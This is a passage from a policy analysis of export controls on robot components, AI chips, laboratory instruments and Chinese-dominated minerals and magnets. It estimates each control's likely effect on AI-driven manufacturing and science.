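| Precision motors | Swiss, German and American firms | Chinese firms supply over half the home market |
| High-end ball screws | THK and NSK (Japan), Schaeffler (Germany) | These three supply about 90% |
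| Planetary roller screws | Japanese and European firms | Imported four in five in 2023 |
| Six-axis force sensors | ATI (United States) | Chinese firms supply most Chinese humanoids |
| Encoders | Tamagawa (Japan), Heidenhain (Germany) | Foreign firms have nearly half the home market |
| Controllers | NXP (Netherlands) for microcontrollers; many firms for driver boards | Makes about 30% of the world's driver boards |
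| Onboard AI computers | Nvidia (United States) | Heavily dependent |
| Batteries | CATL (China) | A leading supplier |

Some of these shares conflict. Cheung gives Harmonic Drive Systems about 85 per cent of the world market for harmonic reducers in 2023, but only 38 per cent of the Chinese market a year earlier. If China buys about half the world's harmonic reducers, as it does with robots, the company's world share could be at most about 70 per cent, even if it had no competitors elsewhere. The lower figure matters more for export controls, because it is the company's share of sales to the buyers that a control would cut off.

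China clearly has a working force-sensor industry. One Chinese maker, Kunwei, sells sensors for 30 per cent less than equivalent ones from ATI. Another, Link-touch, reportedly shipped 70,000 six-axis sensors in the first half of 2025. That is more than five for every humanoid that China made in the whole year, so either many of them went into other machines or someone inflated the count.

Another common claim, that international firms supply 75 per cent of China's robot components, probably overstates the country's dependence on them. VerWey points out that many Chinese suppliers are private companies that sell only at home, so foreign analysts overlook them. It is also unclear how analysts count foreign companies' factories in China, such as Nabtesco's.

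Planetary roller screws are the best candidate for an export control. They carry heavy loads in a humanoid's arms and thighs. VerWey lists them, along with six-axis force sensors and touch sensors, among the few parts that no one can yet mass-produce. Making a precision screw takes dozens of turning, heat-treatment and grinding steps. Foreign firms had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market in 2022, and imports made up about 80 per cent of sales in 2023. If those figures are comparable, China is catching up quickly.

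The previous section's formula can be used to estimate the effect of that ten-point change. If the screws make up a tenth of a robot maker's costs and other versions are poor substitutes (ε = 2), a ban by suppliers with 90 per cent of the market would reduce the maker's output by 21 per cent. With 80 per cent of the market, the loss would be 15 per cent, or only 4 per cent if Chinese screws are good substitutes (ε = 5). Designers can also avoid some of the screws by using joints that turn instead of push, much as German engineers changed their designs to use fewer ball bearings.

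### Japanese revenue and Chinese volume

Two American think tanks seem to disagree about how strong China is in robotics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (June 2026) calls China "still a secondary player" and finds that Japanese and European firms have about 85 per cent of the market for traditional industrial robots. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Robot Deficit* gives China a "decisive lead" in robotics for advanced manufacturing. It also judges that China is rapidly developing top-quality gears and servo motors, which hold a precise position.

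Much of the difference comes from measuring revenue instead of the number of robots. The 85 per cent is a share of global revenue, according to ameliakmichael, who co-wrote the Foundation's report. Chinese firms supplied 195,000 of the 600,000 robots installed worldwide in 2025, or about a third, not counting any they sold abroad. If those robots brought in at most 15 per cent of revenue, the average Chinese robot brought in less than two fifths as much as the average foreign one. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures may cover different years and kinds of robot.

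Foreign firms sell more of the expensive robots that carmakers use than Chinese firms do. Chinese firms supplied 31 per cent of the robots in China's car industry in 2024, 59 per cent in electronics and all of them in textiles, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. This probably explains why the Chinese share of the home market slipped from 57 to 55 per cent in 2025, when foreign suppliers' installations in China grew by 27 per cent and domestic suppliers' by only 15 per cent. Carmakers, which prefer foreign robots, had a record year, buying 38 per cent more robots than in 2024.

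The think tanks also looked at different products. The Foundation's 85 per cent covers traditional industrial arms. The Foundation finds China stronger in collaborative robots, or cobots, which are smaller, cheaper arms that can work safely beside people. Six of the ten largest cobot makers are probably Chinese. The Foundation considers cobots a better guide to future AI-driven robots than traditional arms, which brings its forecast closer to SCSP's. SCSP also scores countries on workforce, government support and raw materials, which revenue share does not measure.

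The count also depends on whether firms are classified by headquarters or by owner. KUKA, one of the four largest robot makers, has its headquarters in Germany but a Chinese owner. The four together have about half of world revenue. If KUKA had a quarter of that half, counting by owner would reduce the Japanese and European share from 85 to about 73 per cent. Germany could still restrict what KUKA ships from German factories, but the Chinese owner has other ways to learn how the company makes its robots.

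The two assessments of gears are compatible, because Leaderdrive could take a quarter of the Chinese market and end Japan's near-monopoly there while Japanese firms still made the best gears. That first quarter would also weaken an export control more than later gains in market share would.

### Proposals to control robot parts

To limit Chinese autonomous weapons, Cheung asked Congress's US-China commission in February 2025 for "targeted" export controls on AI chips, robotic actuators and navigation sensors. (An actuator is the assembly that moves a joint, usually a motor with its reducer or screw.) The proposal depends on cooperation with Japan, Germany and South Korea. By October, Cheung reported Chinese gains in most of these parts and warned that the foreign lead was unlikely to last without restrictions.

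Navigation sensors vary too much to judge as a single target. Two Chinese companies, Hesai and RoboSense, lead the world market for automotive lidar, which maps a vehicle's surroundings with laser light, so a ban on selling lidar to China would achieve little. The case for controls is better for the most precise motion sensors in missiles and military drones. Governments already control those sensors, but they have little to do with factory robots.

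At a House hearing in March 2026, executives from American companies including Boston Dynamics, which makes humanoids, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, instead proposed extending export controls to chips for AI inference, according to Kumar, in *US flags China's humanoid robot surge. Why is Washington worried?*. They also wanted limits on federal purchases of Chinese robots and support for American manufacturing. All three measures would benefit American robot makers, since Chinese companies such as Unitree undercut them on price. Washington has since acted mainly on imports. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026), for example, describes a plan to restrict new foreign humanoids.

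On 30 November 2026 China announced export controls of its own, requiring licences for some legged robots and their joints from 29 December. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026) covers a robot that meets any one of several thresholds, such as weighing 80 kilograms with its battery or reaching 20 kilometres an hour. A joint needs a licence if its maker designed it specially for such a robot and it exceeds both 200 newton-metres of turning force and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its weight.

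China's hardware rules exclude two-legged robots unless they can be joined into a controlled machine, so most humanoids can still be exported freely. But the rules on software and know-how apply to every type of legged robot, according to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026). They cover simulators, systems for training AI models, and the design of dexterous hands. Beijing therefore wants to control who learns to make humanoids, even though it is willing to sell them abroad.

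Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests that Beijing may intend to exploit a "near-monopoly" in many robotics supply chains. That term fits legged robots and magnets better than gears, screws or industrial arms, which the Foundation finds buyers can usually get from suppliers outside China. The ministry says it imposed the controls because the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

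### What a ban on robots or parts would do

If every foreign supplier had stopped selling robots to China at the start of 2025 and Chinese makers had filled none of the gap, China would still have installed 195,000 robots that year, five times as many as the United States. After three years at that rate, it would have about 15 per cent fewer robots than if foreign sales had continued at the 2025 level. With σ = 0.5, this shortfall would reduce factory output by about 8 per cent if robots and AI labour had started in balance, and by about 4 per cent if China had four times as many robots as its AI labour could keep busy. Halving China's chips would reduce output by 33 per cent in the first case and 44 per cent in the second.

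The loss is small because the robots already in Chinese factories would keep working. They would need spare parts, but a worn gearbox is easier to replace than the optics of a lithography machine. Chinese robot makers would also fill much of the gap, though carmakers would struggle to replace the most precise and powerful arms. Only ten companies make a robot that can lift more than 600 kilograms, but two of them are Chinese.

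A ban on parts could hurt more, because Chinese robots contain Japanese and German parts, but Japan and Germany would have to act. American firms lead in six-axis force sensors and make some of the best motors, but the US has little legal authority over the other parts. A Japanese reducer cut on a Japanese machine may contain nothing American, unlike ASML's lithography machines.

Japan and Germany would have strong reasons to refuse export controls. Foreign makers supplied about 159,000 robots to China in 2025, which was at least 39 per cent of their machines, even assuming they supplied every robot installed outside China. China's share of ASML's revenue is smaller. Parts makers are no less exposed. Harmonic Drive Systems is running its plants at half capacity and would find it hard to give up its Chinese customers. Its idle capacity also suggests that harmonic reducers are not a bottleneck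 for robot makers anywhere.

Chinese parts are also much cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, cited by Grant-Chapman and colleagues, estimates that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. It argues that robot makers must build a machine repeatedly to remove small faults, which is quicker and cheaper with manufacturers nearby. Chinese machine shops suit that way of working, since more than 60 per cent of their demand comes from orders of fewer than 50 pieces. Subsidies help too, with Chinese cities typically refunding 17.5 per cent of a robot's price. The median Chinese robot maker earns a profit margin of just under 1 per cent.

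The low prices of Chinese parts make it harder to keep a coalition together, because robot makers outside China want those parts too. The Chinese company Leaderdrive supplied about 13 per cent of the precision reducers at Universal Robots, the Danish cobot maker, in 2018 and 31 per cent in 2019. Another Chinese company supplies reducers for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. If the coalition stopped supplying screws and gears to China, Beijing could withhold the parts that companies in coalition countries buy from China, and Beijing now has licensing rules for some joints. Those companies could find other suppliers for most parts but would pay more.

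The machine tools that cut and grind the parts would be a better target than the parts. Zhang Yueming, chief scientist of a Chinese RV reducer maker, says more than 80 per cent of RV reducers are made in China. But China imports around 90 per cent of the equipment for making them, mostly from Japan. Making high-end screws also depends on foreign equipment. This resembles chipmaking, where the coalition has the most control over the manufacturing equipment.

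Machine tools are still a weaker chokepoint than lithography. Several companies make them, they last for decades, and factories use them for so many products that a seller can't easily tell what a buyer will make. The Toshiba case showed that even a few diverted machines could have a large effect. Governments already require licences for the most precise machine tools, so they now have to decide whether to extend the rules to the grinding machines that make reducers and screws. Doing so would slow the construction of new Chinese plants but leave existing ones running, and China could buy more machines before the new rule took effect.

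### The chips that robots already depend on

The United States has more power over a robot's onboard computer than over its other parts. MERICS reports that most major Chinese robot companies use Nvidia's products in some way. Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's latest Jetson Thor, a small computer that fits inside a robot. American controls have largely left the chips in such computers alone. These chips can do a lot of arithmetic, but their memory is relatively slow and they can't connect to other chips, so they are poor substitutes for the chips that train large models.

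Those same limits make an onboard chip easier for China to replace. It doesn't need high-bandwidth memory, the component that holds back Huawei's data-centre chips. China also needs relatively few onboard chips. At two computers per robot, all the humanoids it made in 2025 would have needed about 26,000 computers, while Huawei is making about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Smugglers could also supply a market that small. The control that robot executives asked for would force Chinese companies to redesign their robots and rewrite software built around Nvidia's tools. That could delay them by a year or more, but it probably wouldn't stop them.

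Chip controls also affect robots through data centres. A humanoid's onboard computer handles balance and quick reactions, and Cheung describes a compromise in which the robot sends only its hardest reasoning to the cloud. If each of the 12,800 humanoids kept one H100-equivalent fully busy, a generous assumption, they would use about 1.5 per cent of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips. At that rate, ten million humanoids would need more than eleven times the computing power of all those chips. Chip controls would then limit how much work the robots could do, unless onboard chips had improved enough to take over the reasoning.

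Training affects robots sooner. Language models learned from text on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of data on what a hand feels when it grips a cable. Companies collect such data by having people wear sensor gloves or steer robots through the same task thousands of times. With enough chips, they can generate much of it in simulation instead. According to Cheung, Nvidia used simulated data to update one of its robot models in 36 hours, when ordinary data collection would have taken several months.

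In this work, chips can substitute for robots' experience, so σ may be well above one. A country with many robots and few chips can gather real data instead of simulating it, and China has built large sites to do this, including one in Tianjin. The higher σ is, the less a chip control sets back such a country. SCSP expects China's huge number of installed robots to give it a growing advantage in data. That advantage is probably smaller than you would expect from the number of robots, because an arm that makes the same weld all day records little data that would help a humanoid pick up a cable.

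Cobots are on average 2.6 times less precise than traditional industrial robots, but ameliakmichael notes that AI can make up for some of the difference. A robot that sees its hand drifting to the left can correct the movement, even if its gears are loose. Better AI would make China's cheaper gears and screws good enough for more jobs, so a ban on Japanese ones would lose much of its effect. If chip controls slow AI progress, they also prolong China's need for foreign precision parts.

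## Laboratory instruments and automation

A model can propose thousands of new enzymes in an afternoon, but someone still has to make and test them. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* contrasts this with mathematics, where computation alone can verify an idea. Laboratories therefore limit AI labour in experimental science much as machines limit it in factories. A government could try to slow a rival's science by withholding instruments. The United States did this in January 2025, when it restricted sales of two kinds of biological instrument to China. It now plans to drop the restriction on one.

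### An AI-run laboratory, step by step

In an experiment published in early 2026, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotech company. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis. This method takes the protein-making machinery out of cells and runs it in a drop of liquid with DNA, amino acids and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so chemists can't simply calculate the best recipe and have to try many.

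Each round of the experiment went roughly like this:

1. GPT-5 wrote a batch of recipes, which software turned into instructions for the machines.
2. A liquid handler, a robot with very fine pipettes, measured the ingredients into plastic plates with rows of tiny wells.
3. The plates went into an incubator, which kept them at a steady temperature while the reactions ran.
4. A plate reader shone light on each well and measured how brightly it glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contained more of it.
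5. GPT-5 analysed the readings, worked out which ingredients seemed to matter, and wrote the next batch.

The system tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates in six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*. Once GPT-5 had a web browser and the relevant papers, it needed three rounds to beat the best previous result. The protein's production cost fell by 40 per cent, and the cost of reagents by 57 per cent. R&D World gives the new cost as $422 a gram, which implies an earlier cost of about $700. Part of the saving came from higher yields. The companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports 27 per cent more protein per litre, which alone would cut the cost per gram by 21 per cent. These production costs exclude the cost of the research.

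The work took six months, or about a month per round, although a cell-free reaction takes only hours. Some of that time probably went to setup, and much of the rest to preparing chemicals, waiting for machines and fixing faults, none of which gets faster with more chips.

Suppose GPT-5 needed one day of each 30-day round and the laboratory needed the other 29. If a chip control halved GPT-5's speed, a round would take 31 days, and the laboratory would complete about 3 per cent fewer rounds a year. If the laboratory ran at half speed instead, a round would take 59 days, and the number of rounds would fall by almost half. The model and the laboratory take turns, so their times add up. This gives the earlier CES function with σ = 0.5 and a very small weight on AI labour. A laboratory with several projects under way would lose less from the chip control, since the model can design one experiment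 while another incubates.

Chips matter more if better designs reduce the number of rounds of experiments needed. A stronger model might achieve in two rounds what took GPT-5 three, finishing a third sooner with no extra equipment. Computing would then replace experiments, so losing access to chips would badly hurt a country short of laboratories.

It is hard to know how far either calculation applies beyond this experiment. A glowing protein is about as easy to measure as anything in biology. Testing whether a drug works takes weeks or months in mice and usually years in people. In that kind of research, laboratory work takes up an even larger share of the time, but choosing the right experiment is also more valuable.

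### The January 2025 rule

The Commerce Department already controls some laboratory automation because it could help someone make weapons. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, exporters need a licence to send certain DNA synthesisers to most countries, and officials refuse it if the sale would make a "material contribution" to biological weapons. In April 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) proposed controls on automated peptide synthesisers, which build short chains of amino acids.

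The bureau's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology*, published in the Federal Register on 16 January 2025, had a different purpose. The bureau argued that the instruments produce large, high-quality biological datasets, which countries of concern could use to train AI systems for military purposes. Its examples were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials inspired by biology and "possibly biological weapons". This makes the rule a direct precedent for controlling an AI input other than chips.

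The first instrument the rule covers is the flow cytometer, which sends cells one at a time past a laser and measures the light from fluorescent labels attached to them. More detectors let a biologist measure more characteristics of each cell at once. The rule applies to cytometers and cell sorters with at least 26 detectors or channels. It also applies to those "specially designed" for spectral analysis, which records each label's whole spectrum and so can tell more labels apart.

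The second is a type of mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. The rule covers instruments that first separate a mixture by liquid chromatography and are "specially designed" for top-down proteomics, the study of whole proteins. Most laboratories use the bottom-up method instead, which cuts proteins into pieces before measuring the pieces' mass. Read narrowly, the rule excludes most mass spectrometers that biologists buy, though exporters could dispute whether it covers an instrument that works with both methods.

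The rule also controls the technology for developing or producing either instrument, but exempts instruments that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised as medical devices. Exports to countries outside a mostly allied group require a licence, though a standing exception covers many of these countries. The exception doesn't cover China, and licence applications for China, Macau, Russia, Iran and several other countries face a presumption of denial.

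The bureau expected about 1,170 extra licence applications a year. If each were for one instrument worth $300,000, a plausible price for a high-end cytometer, the rule would affect about $350 million of trade a year. The figure for China would be lower, because some applications would be for exports to other countries.

Buyers had almost no chance to stock up, because the rule took effect the day it was published. Only instruments already on their way to a port could still be exported without a licence, and they had to leave the country by 18 February.

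*OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that the White House budget office received a final version of the rule in September 2025 and approved it on 11 December. The blogger expected it to be published the following week. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the department's agenda, still lists it as pending. The law firm says the final rule would control more biotechnology equipment but revoke the controls on high-parameter flow cytometers. The department has also withdrawn a separate proposal to control brain-computer interfaces, one of the technologies it had cited as a danger. No final rule on the instruments seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the original controls probably still apply.

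The export controls on laboratory instruments contain a drafting mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to revise a paragraph of its national-security regulations that did not exist, so as of April 2026 the official text of that provision lacks the presumption of denial. This probably doesn't help exporters, because the bureau wrote the same presumption into its regional-stability regulations.

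### Who makes the instruments

Dropping cytometers from the export controls would make sense if China can get them elsewhere, and it probably can. Sony makes spectral cytometers in Japan. Cytek, a Californian company that specialises in them, has a factory in Wuxi, near Shanghai. The United States can restrict the technology Cytek sends to Wuxi, but the company's engineers there already know how to build the machines.

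| Instrument | Leading makers outside China | Chinese makers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencers | Illumina and PacBio (United States), Oxford Nanopore (Britain) | MGI, a strong competitor |
| High-parameter flow cytometers | BD, Beckman Coulter and Cytek (United States), Sony (Japan) | Mindray and others, mainly in simpler clinical models |
| Research mass spectrometers | Thermo Fisher, Agilent, Waters and Bruker (United States), Shimadzu (Japan) | Several, but weak in the best instruments |
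| Liquid handlers | Hamilton (United States and Switzerland), Tecan (Switzerland), Beckman Coulter (United States) | MGI, MegaRobo and others |

Sequencers would be the worst target for export controls. MGI, based in Shenzhen, makes machines for everything from small laboratories to national genome projects, and in 2023 it announced one that it said could sequence a human genome for under $100. In March 2025 China banned Illumina from selling it sequencers, in retaliation for American tariffs. Beijing probably wouldn't have done that if its scientists depended on Illumina's machines.

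Liquid handlers are not a much better target for export controls. The most reliable ones are Swiss or American, but moving small amounts of liquid accurately is much easier than printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese companies already build complete automated laboratories. XtalPi, a Shenzhen drug-discovery company, uses its own robots to run chemistry experiments and feeds the results to AI models.

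Mass spectrometers are the most plausible target, because China still imports most of its best ones. The top instruments combine very good vacuum systems, electronics and ion optics with software that companies have refined over decades. It is harder to tell how many of these instruments the existing rule covers, because customs statistics don't separate mass spectrometers made for whole proteins from the rest, and they group flow cytometers with many other optical instruments.

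The United States would need its allies' help to control mass spectrometers effectively. American companies own most of the leading brands, but Thermo Fisher builds its Orbitraps, the instruments many proteomics laboratories want most, in Bremen, Germany. Bruker also has a large factory in Bremen, and Waters makes mass spectrometers near Manchester, England. American export rules may not apply to an instrument designed and built in Germany unless it uses enough American parts or technology. Japan's Shimadzu could take some of the sales the others lost.

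Even a complete export ban would work slowly. If mass spectrometers last ten years, so that laboratories replace a tenth of them each year, China would have about 30 per cent fewer after three years, assuming its own manufacturers filled none of the gap. Laboratories could slow the decline by using old instruments for longer, though this would be difficult if the ban covered spare parts and servicing.

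A ban would do more harm if China wanted to build more laboratories. If AI models became so good at designing experiments that it was worth having ten times as many laboratories, the existing instruments would meet only a tenth of the demand, and a shortage of new ones would hold back Chinese science until local makers caught up. This is the best argument for acting before the shortage appears. But it depends on a forecast about AI-driven science, and controls introduced now would warn Chinese toolmakers and shield them from foreign competition.

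### Buying the data instead

A Chinese company can get mass spectrometry data without owning a mass spectrometer by sending samples to a contract laboratory in Singapore or Boston and receiving the results as a file. The January 2025 rule restricts the instruments and the know-how for making them, but not this service. The chip controls left a similar gap for rented computing until November 2026.

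Automation widens the gap. OpenAI describes Ginkgo's facility as a cloud laboratory, which customers operate remotely through software. For many experiments, a customer could send a DNA sequence as text and the laboratory could make the molecule on site, so no sample would cross a border. A Chinese model could in principle run the loop described above using only American equipment.

Closing this gap would be easier than policing data centres, at least for now. Few cloud laboratories exist, and they know who their customers are, so a government could require them to check who is behind an order, though ordinary contract laboratories are far more numerous. Another US rule limits transfers to China of bulk genetic data about Americans, but it doesn't cover data on Chinese patients or on non-human organisms such as yeast.

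The larger difficulty with controlling instruments is that the data they produce is easy to copy. A chip can run only so many copies of a model at a time, but an instrument's measurements can train any number of models anywhere. Much of the best biological data, including the protein structures that made AI structure prediction possible, is already free to download. Instrument controls can slow the collection of new data, especially data that companies keep secret, but they can't restrict data that scientists have published.

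Controls on laboratory instruments are better at limiting the testing of particular designs, because a company can't learn from public data whether a molecule its model has just proposed will work. But testing usually needs only ordinary equipment, and a single measurement of brightness was enough to test GPT-5's recipes. The bureau's rule covers instruments that produce unusually rich data, so it has little effect on the basic cycle of proposing and testing designs.

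### China's own laboratories

China has plenty of places to run experiments. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, China's laboratory infrastructure is sophisticated and should help it turn other countries' discoveries into products. State-backed facilities help companies move quickly from research to large-scale production. The Commission is usually hawkish on China, but the drug industry's behaviour supports its judgement here.

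Western drug companies use Chinese contract laboratories because they are fast, cheap and good. WuXi AppTec, the best known, earned nearly two thirds of its 2024 revenue from American customers. In a survey that year by BIO, the American biotech trade association, 79 per cent of 124 companies had at least one contract or product with a Chinese contract manufacturer. They thought switching manufacturers could take up to eight years. In December 2025, Congress passed a measure to reduce this dependence by restricting federal business with some Chinese biotech companies.

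China has more laboratory capacity per unit of computing than the United States, though I know of no good measure of the ratio. So China is probably not the country with plenty of AI labour and too few laboratories.

In experimental biology, that would make chip controls hurt China more than they would hurt a country with equally few chips but worse laboratories. Both countries must still wait equally long for cells to grow and patients to respond, so chip controls will slow drug discovery less than they slow software.

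### What instrument controls cost

Instrument makers sell a lot to China, where Agilent earned nearly a fifth of its 2024 revenue. The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies, argues in *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* that revenue from China pays for investment and jobs in the United States. The council speaks for the sellers, but its point holds for instruments because a company that loses Chinese customers has less to spend on its next model and a Chinese competitor has more. The narrow 2025 rule puts only a small part of these sales at risk, but a ban on all research mass spectrometers would cost much more.

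Medical research would suffer too. Biologists use high-parameter cytometers to study how immune cells respond to cancers and vaccines, and the exemption for authorised medical devices doesn't cover instruments sold only for research. When the rule came out, Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that it concentrated on countries of concern while preserving beneficial uses elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). But some of the Chinese laboratories that would lose access are testing drugs for American companies, which means that preserving uses elsewhere doesn't protect American drug trials that rely on them.

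China could also retaliate in biotechnology. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said it would require exporters to register before selling 40 more items in AI, biotechnology and solar power, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the proposed controls could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies. Beijing could go further and stop Chinese laboratories from working for American drug companies, which would delay many of those companies' projects. But this would cost WuXi AppTec most of its revenue.

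## Minerals, magnets and batteries that China can withhold

China refines most of the world's rare earths, makes nearly all of the strongest magnets, and leads in germanium and battery materials. Robots, data centres and chipmaking tools need these materials, so China is the country best placed to impose export controls on several complements to AI labour.

### From ore to motor

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom occur in rich deposits. Neodymium and praseodymium, alloyed with iron and boron, make some of the strongest permanent magnets. Small additions of dysprosium or terbium stop these magnets from weakening when they get hot.

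Miners crush the ore and concentrate the useful minerals. A refinery then separates the elements, which is difficult because they are chemically similar. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metal and then alloy powder. A magnet maker presses the powder into shape and bakes, or sinters, it. In a motor, the magnets push against the magnetic field of wire coils and turn the shaft. Stronger magnets allow a smaller, lighter motor, which matters in a robot's wrist.

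The first three figures in the table are for 2024 and come from *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy security. The other rows use the robot and lithography figures given earlier.

| Step | China's share |
| --- | --- |
| Mining of magnet rare earths | 60% |
| Refining | 91% |
| Sintered magnets | 94%, up from about 50% in 2005 |
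| Precision motors | More than half of its home market |
| Industrial robots | About a third of those installed worldwide in 2025 |
| Humanoid robots | About 90% of those made in 2025 |
| EUV lithography machines | None |

A new mine in Australia or California does little to reduce a robot maker's dependence on China if the ore still has to be refined there. Goujon and colleagues list chipmaking tools among the products that use these magnets, so ASML probably depends on Chinese refineries to build its machines, including those it can't sell to China.

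### Germanium and batteries

Fibre-optic cable carries data as light through a glass core, and a little germanium in the core keeps the light from escaping. According to Goujon and colleagues, a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. They put China's share of germanium production at about 79 per cent.

Germanium is a by-product of zinc, and the amounts are too small for a higher germanium price to justify opening a zinc mine. Existing smelters may recover more if the price rises, but they are struggling financially. The IEA reported in July 2026 that the fees smelters earn for processing zinc had turned negative.

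Goujon and colleagues seem to overstate the risk that a germanium shortage could stall data centre construction. Fibre is a small part of a data centre's cost, so builders can outbid most other buyers. For undersea cables, manufacturers also make fibre with a pure silica core, adding fluorine to the outer glass instead of germanium to the core. Switching to this fibre would take time and money, but the option limits what China can gain from a long embargo.

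Batteries power mobile robots, back up data centres and store electricity for the grid. China accounts for at least 80 per cent of many steps in making them, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). It accounts for at least 95 per cent of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type most grid storage uses. South Korea is the largest alternative source of battery materials, but it imports many of the ingredients from China. A cut-off would hurt American AI mainly by making the electricity shortage worse.

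### China's controls since 2023

The Carnegie Endowment paper *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) traces the controls up to February 2025. The table continues the sequence and lists each measure with the American action that came shortly before it.

| Date | Chinese measure | Earlier American action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Chip controls of October 2022 |
| October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Second package of chip controls |
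| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Controls on memory and chipmaking tools, one day earlier |
| February 2025 | Limits on tungsten, indium and other metals | Tariffs |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign-made goods, battery materials and processing equipment | Extension of the American blacklist to subsidiaries |
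| June 2026 | Ban on supplying dual-use goods to ten American companies | Pentagon's listing of Chinese companies as military-linked |

The October 2025 package was the broadest. Its Notice 61 would have applied Chinese export law to goods made abroad. According to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), a foreign-made magnet would need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. One cent's worth of Chinese dysprosium in a ten-euro German magnet would be enough. The same threshold applied to sputtering targets, the slabs of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films.

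The notice also covered listed items that foreign factories make with Chinese rare-earth technology, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. CSET's translation, *MOFCOM Notice 2025 61* (2025), shows that officials would in principle refuse sales to foreign military users, companies on China's control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. The new American blacklist rule treated subsidiaries in much the same way.

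Jones Day describes the rule as covering specific categories of magnets and sputtering targets, while the IEA describes it as also covering parts and assemblies that contain the materials. On the IEA's reading, both a robot joint and the magnet inside it could need a licence. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce the rule everywhere, but think that threatening to use it against a few companies might be enough to change the policies of those companies' governments.

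The rule on foreign-made goods never took full effect. Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea, and on 7 November 2025 China suspended six of the October notices for a year (MOFCOM, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号*, 2025). It also suspended the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington suspended its rule extending the blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China had therefore used minerals to get an American export control lifted, at least temporarily.

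### When the suspension ran out

On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, Beijing extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

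Much of China's export control system stayed in force. Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths that China controlled in April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also still prohibits sales to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

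The second extension came five days after the American rule on overseas data centres took effect, and a week after China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against it. Retaliation is therefore not automatic. But Beijing gives up little with a two-month extension, and it can still use the threat in negotiations over the truce.

China is also preparing to control technology that it used to share freely. Its draft controls of 16 October 2026 cover 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and could restrict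 models with two trillion parameters or more.

The exemptions are wide. The controls would still let foreign customers use Chinese models through apps and websites, and would not cover technology that developers have already published, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

These AI controls would give Beijing little power over American developers, whose best models are ahead of China's. The 12 solar technologies in the draft may matter more, because American data centres are short of electricity. The technologies include methods of making polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels.

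### What the rare-earth controls did

Chinese exports of the controlled rare earths and magnets fell sharply in April and May 2025. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and some cut production or temporarily closed factories. Chinese officials later granted licences and exports recovered, but prices outside China stayed high. The IEA's July 2026 outlook put European prices for gallium, dysprosium and terbium at about five times Chinese ones, and for germanium at almost three times.

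The December 2024 ban on gallium and germanium did less damage. The Carnegie Endowment found that the 2023 licensing rules had prompted buyers to stockpile, and that some material had probably reached the United States through other countries.

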